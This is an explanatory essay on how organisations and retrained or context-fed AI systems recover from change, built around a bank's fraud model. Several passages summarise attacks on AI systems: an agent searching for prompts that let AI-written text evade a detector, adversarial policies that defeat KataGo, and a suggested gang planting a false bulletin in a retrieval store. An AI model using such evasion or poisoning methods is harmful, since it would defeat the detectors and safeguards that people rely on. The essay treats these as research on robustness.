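In Posen and Levinthal's simulation, each organisation repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown chances of success and learns only about the option it picks. In each period, a shock occurs with probability $\eta$ and gives each option an even chance of getting a new success rate. What an organisation knows about an option therefore stays true for $2/\eta$ periods on average. If shocks come in 1% of periods, that is 200 periods, plenty of time to profit from a discovery. If they come in 32% of periods, it is about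 six, so an organisation that tried all ten options in turn would find its first results out of date before it had finished. As shocks became more frequent, the best amount of exploration rose at first, while they were still very rare, and then fell.

They also found that change made organisations explore more even when their strategy stayed the same. Options that used to look excellent start to disappoint, so the organisation's options look more alike and it switches between them more often. A manager who responds to a turbulent market by ordering more experiments may be adding to an increase in exploration that has already happened.

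Posen and Levinthal's real-world example is the car industry after 2007, when oil prices rose and American buyers turned to smaller cars. General Motors moved resources into the all-electric Volt, while Ford concentrated on improving the engines it already made. By the time the Volt went on sale in 2010, oil was cheaper and customers had less money. Posen and Levinthal concede that a later rise in fuel prices could make GM's investment pay off. We can't judge which policy was better from one pair of companies chosen with hindsight, but the case shows how slow exploration can finish after the conditions that prompted it have changed.

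The simulated organisations also had a serious handicap, because they judged each option by its average over their entire history. If an option succeeds 80 times in its first 100 trials and its success rate then drops to 20%, the average takes another 100 trials to fall to 50%. An average of only the latest 20 trials would fall to 50% after ten. LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014) argue in *Pack Light on the Move* that Posen and Levinthal had therefore studied organisations that couldn't learn properly in a changing world. When they ran the original simulation for 5,000 periods instead of 500, the average reward at a moderate level of exploration was 0.61 without shocks and about 0.2 with a shock every 200 periods, on a scale where random choice earns zero.

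LiCalzi and Marchiori gave the organisations a simple way to forget. An organisation compares the older half of its record on an option with the newer half, and the more they differ, the more likely it is to delete the older half. In the fuller version, each deletion also resets its estimate of every option it hasn't tried since the previous deletion. These organisations did much better than the original organisations when there were shocks, and about as well when there were none. In the long run, the best amount of exploration fell steadily as shocks became more frequent, without the initial rise that Posen and Levinthal had reported, which strengthened the case for exploring less.

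So an organisation facing frequent change may gain more from forgetting promptly than from experimenting more. Neither simulation includes people who can be told what has changed, or opponents who respond to the organisation's choices, and a bank that explored less against a gang might simply become more predictable. The result most relevant to a bank is that resetting neglected options helped so much. An organisation constantly sees evidence that its current method is failing, but it sees no evidence that a method it gave up years ago would now work. If the bank stopped phoning customers about odd payments because the calls rarely turned anything up, its recent records won't show that the safe-account scam has made those calls worth trying again.

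## How AI systems that retrain adjust to change

Training is a small part of the series of tasks that determines how fast a retrained model recovers from a change.

### One update from start to finish

In the running example, the bank's model takes nine weeks to recover from a new scam, and waiting for labels takes eight of them. The table breaks down the remaining week. The times are invented, though the day and a half for detection matches the earlier calculation for 50 labels a day.

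| Stage | Time | Does more computing power shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the first labels | 8 weeks | No |
| Detecting the drift | 1.5 days | No |
| Gathering enough labelled cases | 2 days | No |
| Training | 1 hour | Yes |
| Validating the new version | 1.5 days | Partly |
| Approving it | 1 day | No |
| Deploying it, first on a few payments | 1 day | No |

The update takes about 1,500 hours, one of which is spent on training. Doubling the bank's computing power would cut training time by half an hour and shorten any part of the validation that involves rerunning the model on old cases.

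Training times this short are realistic. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, studied a model that forecasts how many children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. They report that fully retraining it takes about five minutes on four high-end graphics chips. But *Temporal Generalization* (2025) calls frequent retraining economically impractical for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

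More computing power also helps where a computer can produce the labels. Companies that sell detectors of AI-written text can have a new language model rewrite texts by people, and every rewrite is a correctly labelled example. But updating a detector still takes time. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested Pangram, a leading commercial detector, after the language model GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026. Pangram flagged only 34% of the scientific abstracts GPT-5.4 had written, although it was nearly perfect on older models. A new version in May did much better, so recovery took roughly two to three months. In Pangram's own test, the detector had caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts, and Ren and colleagues don't know why the results differ. The delay may apply only to texts like the ones they tested.

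How often to go through all this is a question of cost. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of mistakes. In a simple version, each update costs $C$, and the daily cost of errors grows by $g$ for every day since the last update. With an update every $T$ days, the average daily cost is

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{gT}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } T = \sqrt{2C/g}.$$

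Suppose an update costs £2,000, of which £200 is computing and the rest is staff time, and $g$ is £10. The bank should then retrain every 20 days. If computing were free, the best interval would be 19 days.

### Analysts as a reserve

While the bank waits for a repaired model, it can send more payments to its analysts. Wang and Rachev (2026) model this mathematically in *Operating Imperfect AI*. They put the lag between detecting drift and deploying a repaired model at "hours to weeks", but did not measure it.

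Each case arrives with a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1. The firm sends the case to a person if

$$c(s,\theta) \ge c_h + \Delta V,$$

where $c(s,\theta)$ is the expected cost of letting the AI decide, $\theta$ is the current state of drift, $c_h$ is the cost of a human review, and $\Delta V$ is the cost of making the queue one case longer. In their simulation, $c$ is $50s^2$ in normal times and $100s^2$ during drift, and a review costs 2. If the queue is so short that $\Delta V$ is about zero, people get every case with a score above 0.20, or above 0.14 during drift. If a long queue raises $\Delta V$ to 6, those cut-offs become 0.40 and 0.28. Drift therefore sends people more cases, and a backlog sends them fewer. The drift half of that result needs an extra assumption, that the higher cost of mistakes outweighs the extra crowding that a long period of drift will bring.

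The simulation covers a content-moderation office with five reviewers. Average total cost was 58.4 with a fixed cut-off, 27.0 with a policy that adjusted to the queue but ignored drift, and 26.1 with the full policy. Adjusting to the queue therefore accounted for about 97% of the reduction. Responding to drift had a larger effect on safety, cutting the rate of severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%. I would give little weight to the comparison with the fixed cut-off, which looks badly chosen. It left an average of 0.22 cases waiting or under review, so the five reviewers were nearly idle while the severe error rate was 41%. Repairs in the simulation also take only five minutes on average.

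Wang and Rachev's capacity limit is more useful for long repairs. They prove that no policy can be both safe and stable if the average number of cases that must go to people, across good and bad periods, exceeds what the staff can handle. Suppose analysts can review 40 payments an hour, and must review 20 in normal times and 80 while the model is out of date. If ten normal weeks alternate with nine-week repairs, the average is 48 an hour, which exceeds their capacity. With one-week repairs, it is about 25. Faster retraining therefore reduces the number of analysts the bank needs. But a backlog can still form when the average is under the limit. In a 40-hour week, a one-week repair leaves 1,600 payments waiting, and the analysts need two more weeks to clear them.

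The model also assumes that human review is perfect and that risk scores still pick out the doubtful cases. The safe-account scam breaks both assumptions. If the fraud model gives such a payment a score of 0.02, the formula puts the cost of a mistake at 0.04 even during drift, far below the cost of a review. When one of these payments did reach the analyst, the analyst approved it. A reserve of people helps most when the fraud model's scores have become uncertain, and much less when the scores are confident but wrong.

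### How fast models age

Most models get worse without updates, even when the data doesn't change abruptly. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, leaving out any dataset with abrupt changes. They trained each model on a year of data and tested it on later data, repeating this with many starting dates and gaps between training and testing. Performance deteriorated with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, though this figure doesn't measure by how much. The choice of model also mattered. On one dataset, a neural network did well for a year and then began to fail, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout.

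More recent studies find that models become outdated at very different speeds in different fields. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on patients admitted to Hong Kong hospitals in 2018. A model trained on 2008 data predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on 2017 data. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of the web addresses that malware generates to contact its operators. Detectors trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first but deteriorated rapidly within one or two years, so yearly retraining helped only briefly. The obvious difference between the two fields is that malware authors are trying to avoid detection.

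Retraining works well against ordinary drift. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the accuracy of a model that predicts engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums declined over a year but jumped back after each quarterly retraining. The children's-hospital study tested more retraining schedules by replaying five years of records as if the model were in use. The table gives the average daily error in the predicted number of beds needed.

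| Retraining | Average error (beds a day) |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 2.73 |
| Every six months | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 4.08 |
| Never | 7.69 |

The difference between weekly and monthly retraining was small enough to be due to chance. By 2024, the model that had never been retrained was wrong by 10.6 beds a day, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. Its AUC had fallen only from 0.852 to 0.799, so it could still tell fairly well which children were more likely to need a bed. Its main problem was that it underestimated how many would need one, so monitoring only the AUC would have missed most of the decline in accuracy.

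### The COVID-19 shock

COVID-19 changed hospitals much faster than this. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's sepsis tool, which had missed two thirds of cases in earlier tests. They compared one week of alerts from three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with one week from three weeks after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

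Part of this rise came from a change in who was in hospital. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. If none of the missing patients had ever set off alerts, the same 953 daily alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share to only 14%. The rest of the rise to 21% needs another explanation. COVID-19 patients may really have been deteriorating, or the tool may have wrongly flagged their symptoms as sepsis. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the tool's accuracy, so the rise doesn't prove that the model failed.

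The University of Michigan's hospital system switched off the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. People stopped the damage before anyone had repaired the model. But the nurses also had to answer the alerts during a pandemic. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts. The reserve in Wang and Rachev's model has the same weakness if one shock both degrades the AI and overloads the staff.

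Regular retraining would have helped only partly. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) simulated admission prediction from 2018 to 2023 at another hospital in Western Australia, which treats adults and children. The original model was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day. Retraining every six months cut this to 4.0 and every three months to 4.5, with no significant difference between the two. But the error rose over the six years even with retraining, and performance deteriorated most in early 2022, during the state's first large COVID-19 wave.

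The researchers' explanation is that each retraining used all the earlier data. By the end of March 2022, the records covered 25 quarters, so the first quarter of the wave made up only about 4% of the training set. The children's-hospital study used a rolling window, and its weekly model had an error of 2.2 beds in that quarter, below its five-year average. The theory of windows predicts this, but the two studies also differed in their patients and retraining schedules.

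### Why retraining more often can backfire

Using only the newest data can also hurt performance. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tested clinical models at two hospital systems. At one of them, Duke, the model trained on only the latest year of records declined the most over two years, by 11.5%. One likely reason is that it overfitted to quirks in that year's data.

A system that updates after every mistake is even more exposed to noise. Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, propose waiting until mistakes accumulate. If $s_t$ measures how surprising the latest outcome was, the system keeps a running total

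$$u_t = \lambda u_{t-1} + s_t$$

and updates only when $u_t$ reaches a threshold. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and a threshold of 4, a single surprise of 3 fades away without an update. A surprise of 1 in every period triggers one in the eighth period.

So far, the main proven benefit of updating selectively is fewer updates, and there is little evidence that it improves accuracy. On real data, the selective system had almost the same error as a system that updated continuously and one that never updated, perhaps because only two of the datasets had drifted much. In simulated drift, selective and continuous updating both helped a lot, and continuous updating did 0.3% better on squared error.

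Frequent retraining can also make a model lose patterns it learned earlier. If the bank retrains in November on the latest three months of cases, the training set contains none of last December's gift-card scams. The bank can mix in a sample of older cases, but if it keeps too many, the model will rely too heavily on outdated data, like the hospital model trained mostly on the years before COVID-19.

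Some networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one setting, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model. Resetting a small share of little-used units during training largely prevented this decline. A model that takes five minutes to train is easier to retrain from scratch each time, so the problem is more serious for networks that need too much computation to restart.

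The hardest problem to fix may be that a model's decisions affect its next training data. Suppose a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, and the patient never develops sepsis. In the record, the alert now looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on many such records will learn that patients like this one are at low risk and stop raising the alerts that protected them. More frequent retraining makes this happen sooner.

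A bank can guard against biased training data by releasing a random sample of the payments its model would have blocked. If the model would block 1,000 payments a week and the bank releases 2% of them, it gets 20 unbiased labels, each of which counts as 50 cases in training. If 18 of the 20 turn out to be fraud, the bank loses the money from those 18 payments to confirm that the model was right about them.

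### Adapting before the labels arrive

If getting labels is the slowest stage, a system that needs none could recover much sooner. Ren and colleagues built one for detecting AI-written text. It starts with texts known to be by people and a batch of new, unlabelled texts, then looks for a rule that accepts all the known human texts but as few of the new ones as possible. This works because AI-written texts resemble one another, so several hundred with the same oddities stand out even though a single one is hard to judge. Training the detector takes about 20 minutes on one graphics chip.

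To test the adaptive method, the researchers had an AI agent search for instructions that would make AI-written abstracts pass as human. Pangram's detection rate dropped from 96% to 27%, while the adaptive method caught 93%. They then ran three rounds in which the agent attacked each new detector. In the last round, a conventional detector retrained on all the earlier attacks caught 49% of the AI-written texts, and the adaptive one caught 99%.

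The comparison deliberately gives the adaptive method an advantage, because it sees a batch containing the new attack before it has to judge it. That is the point of the design, and a real service could do the same with the texts its users submit. But the method has a hard limit. If $TV$ is the total variation distance between human and AI-written text, which is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they never overlap, then no detector's average accuracy on the two classes can exceed

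$$\frac{1 + TV}{2}.$$

At $TV = 0.1$, the best possible detector is right 55% of the time. The safe-account scam is again close to the worst case, because $TV$ is near zero for the data the bank holds. To detect it better, the bank would need new information, such as whether the customer was on the phone while making the payment.

### An opponent who answers every repair

Go is a useful test of retraining against an opponent, because the rules stay the same and only the opponent's strategy changes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, which plays better than any human. Amateurs can beat the attacker, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by leading it into positions that KataGo badly misjudged. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

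KataGo's developers then began training it on positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that repair and two others by training new attackers, which won 91% of games against the repaired KataGo, 81% against a version that had been through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against a program with a different type of neural network. Some of the repairs stopped the old attacks, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same idea.

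This is strong evidence that a system can be far better than people on average and still recover poorly from a hostile change. After retraining, KataGo could handle the examples, but the underlying weakness remained. Amateurs don't share that weakness, so humans do have an advantage here.

It is less clear how far this result applies to fraud detection. The attackers could play as many games as they needed against a copy that never changed, while a gang testing a bank's model gets far fewer attempts and learns less from each. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, because nobody can play millions of rounds against an analyst whose state of mind stays fixed. Analysts may have equally bad blind spots that no one has had the chance to search for.

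### Who approves the update

US bank regulators give banks some freedom to update models quickly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but the guidance allows a bank to use one before validation if the business need is urgent. The bank should then tell users about the model's limits, and perhaps restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) issues the same guidance for national banks and withdraws older documents, including one on credit scoring from 1997.

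The guidance sets no waiting period, so if a bank takes six months to approve a retrained fraud model, that is largely the bank's own choice. The guidance also excludes simple fixed rules from its definition of a model, so a US bank could introduce something like the £1,000 limit without validating it as a model. This is one reason written rules tend to arrive before retrained models.

The April guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, gives bank examiners a separate framework for them. Despite its title, it covers what regulators used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC confirms that the April principles still apply to other models. The framework suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, whatever the technology, so even a simple agent may need close oversight if it can move money.

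Medical devices are subject to stricter rules, and a significant change to a product can require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For AI, the agency allows a predetermined change control plan. As the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains, a company describes future changes in its original application, including how it will test each one and what the risks are, and the FDA authorises them together with the product. The company can then make those updates without a new application. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), was issued in August 2025 and replaced the December 2024 version. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application.

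With such a plan, approval comes before the change happens, which could take months off the recovery time. It works best for changes to the model that a company can describe in advance, such as retraining on each hospital's latest patients with the same inputs and pass mark. A plan like this written in 2019 would have covered some of the adjustment to COVID-19, even though it couldn't have named the disease. If the model had needed a new input, such as the result of a test that didn't exist yet, the company would probably have had to apply again.

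## How AI systems that reason over fresh information adjust to change

Fresh context can change what a language model does within seconds, without any retraining. The context, meaning all the text the model receives before it responds, can hold instructions, worked examples, documents that software has retrieved from a store, web search results, and notes the model wrote during earlier jobs. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for a payment and $c$ for the context, the model's estimate of the chance of fraud is

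$$P_\theta(\text{fraud} \mid x, c).$$

Retraining changes $\theta$, while fresh information changes $c$ and affects the very next case.

### One bulletin, one payment

Suppose the bank has a language model that can release a payment or ask someone to phone the customer first. In week 3, a customer sends £900 from the usual phone to a new account. The model estimates the chance of fraud at 1 in 2,000, so the expected loss is 45p. A phone call costs £3, so the model releases the payment.

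In week 4, the bulletin about the safe-account scam arrives, and an employee adds it to the bank's document store. In week 5, another customer sends £900 to a new account. Software searches the store for texts that match the payment and adds the bulletin to the model's context. According to the bulletin, victims pay from their own phones into accounts they have never paid before. The payment fits this description, although it is too small to trigger the bank's £1,000 rule. The model now estimates the chance of fraud at 1 in 100, for an expected loss of £9, so it flags the payment for a phone call. Any estimate above 1 in 300 would also have led to a call.

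If the search fails to find the bulletin for the next payment, the model goes back to 1 in 2,000, because it has kept nothing. Even when the search works, the model has to let the bulletin override what it learned in training and then act correctly.

### New documents against old training

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares experiments that seem to disagree about whether models believe a new document. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the key name in a passage with a different one, and models stuck to their trained answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that contradicted the models' training, and models followed the passage 96% of the time. The review attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Quantity also matters, since models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on memory less than 3.6% of the time. A bank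 should therefore expect a model to be more likely to believe a bulletin that explains the scam than a single line announcing it.

But a model also adapts poorly if it accepts everything in its context as true. The same review reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it was supposed to answer from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained plausible but misleading text. A gang could exploit this by planting a convincing false bulletin. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflict between context and memory lowered performance on every type of task that needed knowledge, whichever of the two the model was supposed to use.

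There is also some evidence that models use new information least when they most need it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that context influenced models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable predicted this effect better than how well known it was. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), which studies models that use text processed in advance, found that a model often repeated an outdated fact even when its context also contained the correction. A bank that adds a new bulletin should therefore probably delete the old one.

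### Outdated software interfaces

Programmers face this problem whenever a software library changes the names or inputs of its functions. For *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 such updates made to Python libraries after December 2023. They asked 11 models trained on earlier data to write code using each updated function, then ran the code.

| What the models received | Tried to use the update | Code that ran, among those attempts |
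|---|---|---|
| A short notice of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| The notice and full documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |
| Both, with instructions to reason and check the result | 95.0% | 73.9% |

Multiplying across each row shows that the code used the update and ran in roughly 32% of all attempts when the model was told about the change without detail, 62% when it was told in detail, and 70% when it also reasoned beforehand and checked the finished code. Most of that last gain came from checking the code rather than from reasoning beforehand.

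Stale knowledge explains only part of the failures. When the models were given documentation, their code ran in 77% of attempts where a different function replaced the old one, 64% where the function was new, and 58% where a familiar function had changed slightly. The low figure for slight changes is consistent with knowledge of the old version interfering. But new functions have no old version, and 36% of those attempts still failed, so many of these models were weak programmers. They are also several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

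Search doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find the right call for a mathematical function in a particular library version, even though it could search the web.

### Changes that nobody announces

Newer models do much better on software tasks, but their success rate still drops a lot when something changes without notice. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) started with tasks that an AI agent could complete by typing commands into a computer. They looked at successful attempts, identified something each had relied on, and changed it. For example, if an agent had saved its results in a certain folder, they might make that folder read-only. The goal stayed the same and the task was still solvable. Seven models tried both versions, and the table gives the percentage of attempts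 that succeeded.

| Set of tasks | All models, original | All models, changed | GPT-5.5, original | GPT-5.5, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1 | 53.4 | 97.0 | 74.5 |
| TB-Lite | 63.6 | 37.6 | 93.2 | 71.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2 | 39.8 | 88.8 | 79.7 |

A model's success on the original tasks didn't reliably predict how well it performed after the changes. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 before the changes (94.5% against 92.7%) but lower after them (61.9% against 74.7%).

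The researchers then stated the exact change in the instructions, without saying what to do about it. They measured the benefit as

$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{told}} - P_{\text{changed}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{changed}}},$$

where each $P$ is a success rate. A model that falls from 80% to 50%, and reaches 71% when told, has a $\rho$ of 0.7. The average on Endless Terminals was 0.717. Most of the loss therefore came from having to work out what had changed, and a bulletin removes that part of the job.

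Models that adapted well differed from those that adapted poorly more in whether they revised their approach than in whether they noticed the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its approach in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The weaker models tended to repeat the failed step or give up.

Training can improve how well a model adjusts to change. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a mix of ordinary and altered tasks. It completed 27.6% of new altered tasks, compared with 11.1% after the same amount of training on ordinary tasks only. Both training methods led to about the same performance on unaltered tasks.

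No people took the test, so it doesn't show whether a human programmer would have lost less. The changes were also chosen to break a working strategy. Most updates to real software break nothing, so the losses in everyday use should be smaller.

### When the rewarded choice switches

Psychologists have a simpler test of unannounced change, in which the choice that earns a reward suddenly stops earning it. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave a version to people and language models. Each turn shows one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", and the player answers left or right. Every 15 to 32 turns, the correct answers for all four words swap. After one error, a player who understands this knows that the answers for the other three words have swapped too.

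People showed this understanding in a larger share of sessions than the models did. In the sessions that showed it, people were right over 90% of the time on the turn after their first error, and open models about 80% of the time. Larger open models showed it more often than smaller ones, and proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally showed it more often than open ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Zeng and Wang dropped 17 of the 58 human sessions for overall accuracy below 80%, while model sessions only needed better-than-chance accuracy just before the switches. The open models also had to answer "left" or "right" without first reasoning in writing. But a separate experiment supports the human result. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), 32 people chose between two options,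 one always rewarded and the other never rewarded. When the rewards swapped, people typically made one error and recovered at once.

Some models recover more gradually, and some never do. *S1CogBench* (2026) tests models designed for quick decisions. In the first five turns after a switch, the three that adapted best chose the better option 37% to 55% of the time. By turns 15 to 19 they chose it 83% to 91% of the time, while four others were still between 43% and 55%. Another model picked the same option on all 800 turns. The probability it assigned to that option moved between 0.56 and 0.93, so it responded to the rewards, but never enough to change its choice. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, responded only weakly to a switch at turn 50, and in some runs it didn't respond.

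One likely cause of failures like these is that models settle on a choice too early. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek two options, X and Y, that each paid 25% of the time. People split their choices almost evenly, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between participants. Under one setting, Gemini chose X 61% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between runs. That is close to the maximum possible, so most runs must have stuck almost entirely to one letter. This does no harm while both options are equally good, but if the neglected one improves, a model that never tries it won't detect the change, like the bank that stopped phoning its customers.

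Two card-sorting experiments in which the sorting rule changes without warning reached opposite conclusions. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found every model well below human accuracy, and no sign that they improved the longer a new rule was in force. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that its model learned rules efficiently and performed well overall. Most of the model's errors came from sticking to the old rule.

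On balance, people seem to have been better than the language models of 2025 at abandoning a choice that had stopped being rewarded. This is much less certain for the models of late 2026, because the leading ones have improved greatly at a related task.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public. According to *VISTA* (2026), ten people tried each game for the first time, and a game stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the participants came to a test centre in San Francisco and earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved.

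The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Let $h$ be the median number of actions among people who completed a level and $a$ the number the AI used. An AI that needs more actions than the median gets a share of the credit equal to

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

so one that needs twice as many keeps only 25%. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, time spent thinking costs nothing.

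In the spring of 2026, people were far ahead of AI systems on ARC-AGI-3. ddxgz reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The later scores below come from *Results*, which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, keeps up to date.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
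| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Cheaper models are still far behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October, so a bank that chooses a model by price may not get this ability.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, with people. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even if AI could finish the games.

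Astra's score depended heavily on what it could carry forward from one request to the next. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% with only the notes it chose to write and 98.6% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Its parameters were the same throughout. ARC Prize began reporting the second method alongside the first only with Astra, so some of the jump between July and September probably comes from better handling of context.

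The human baseline is reasonably demanding, because people who got stuck on a level don't count towards its median. But it measures ordinary people seeing a game for the first time without a notepad, not experts. The games are also deterministic, so every action gives accurate feedback immediately, whereas a fraud desk gets noisy feedback weeks later. Unlike the reward-switching tests, which require unlearning, a new game mostly requires learning. ARC-AGI-3 is very strong evidence that an AI system with fixed parameters can learn unfamiliar rules from less experience than people need, but weaker evidence about how well it recovers when familiar rules stop working.

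### Are notes enough?

People disagree about whether this kind of learning can replace continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill after training ends. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, argues that an AI can't do a whole job as well as a person if it can only pass notes from one session to the next. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time and writes notes for the next beginner, who does the same. However many students take a turn, no set of notes would let a beginner play well at the first attempt. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever shares Patel's concern, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* compares the current situation to amnesia, because a model loses what it learned in context when the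 conversation ends.

Patel complains that a model gradually picks up his writing style during a session and has lost it by the next. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel could start each session with a well-chosen set of examples. Better memory should make this easier. *When Memories Get Good* observes that earlier models kept bringing up stored notes when they were irrelevant, and that newer ones do so less. Models may also soon be able to hold far more in context. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. A context of 15 million tokens, the word fragments that models read, would hold 500 days of work at 30,000 tokens a day.

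The saxophone is a good example of a skill that nobody can write down, but it is a poor comparison for a scam bulletin. A language model given the bulletin has already been trained on text about banks, phones and lies, so it is more like an experienced musician reading a new score. Patel's argument is much stronger for the judgement an analyst develops over years than for the details of this month's scam.

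Astra's results support both sides. They show that a model can learn a great deal without changing its parameters, but also that the notes it wrote omitted much of what it had figured out.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating one small model, Qwen3-8B, including some that rewrite its instructions and some that retrain its parameters. In one experiment, the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia while keeping facts that hadn't. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites and tests the instructions, did best on the changed facts, with a final score of 0.24 out of 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. That score fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15, for one method that retrained the parameters while holding them close to their previous state. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, improved on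 changed facts without a similar drop on unchanged facts.

The ranking of the methods changed with the task. When the model had to learn three unrelated subjects in turn, GEPA raised its performance on financial questions by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model learned the next subject. The retraining method that had damaged unchanged facts now retained the most of what the model had learned. GRPO did badly when feedback was noisy. These results suggest that no single way of updating suits every kind of change, but they come from one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, so they are a poor guide to the best systems.

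Changing the parameters is also becoming less risky. Much of the worry about forgetting comes from experiments where the new data had nothing in common with the old. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued training models on web data from after their original cut-off, which overlaps with what they had already seen, and found little forgetting. The two approaches may also help each other. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* tests whether a model that works out its task from context can change its parameters more precisely.

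In a changing environment, the choice between training knowledge into a model and supplying it in documents should probably depend more on how long the knowledge will stay true than on which method is more powerful. A bank can delete a bulletin about a scam the day the scam ends, but it can't easily remove that scam from a model's parameters. Knowing how to question a worried customer will still be useful in five years, so it is worth training into the model.

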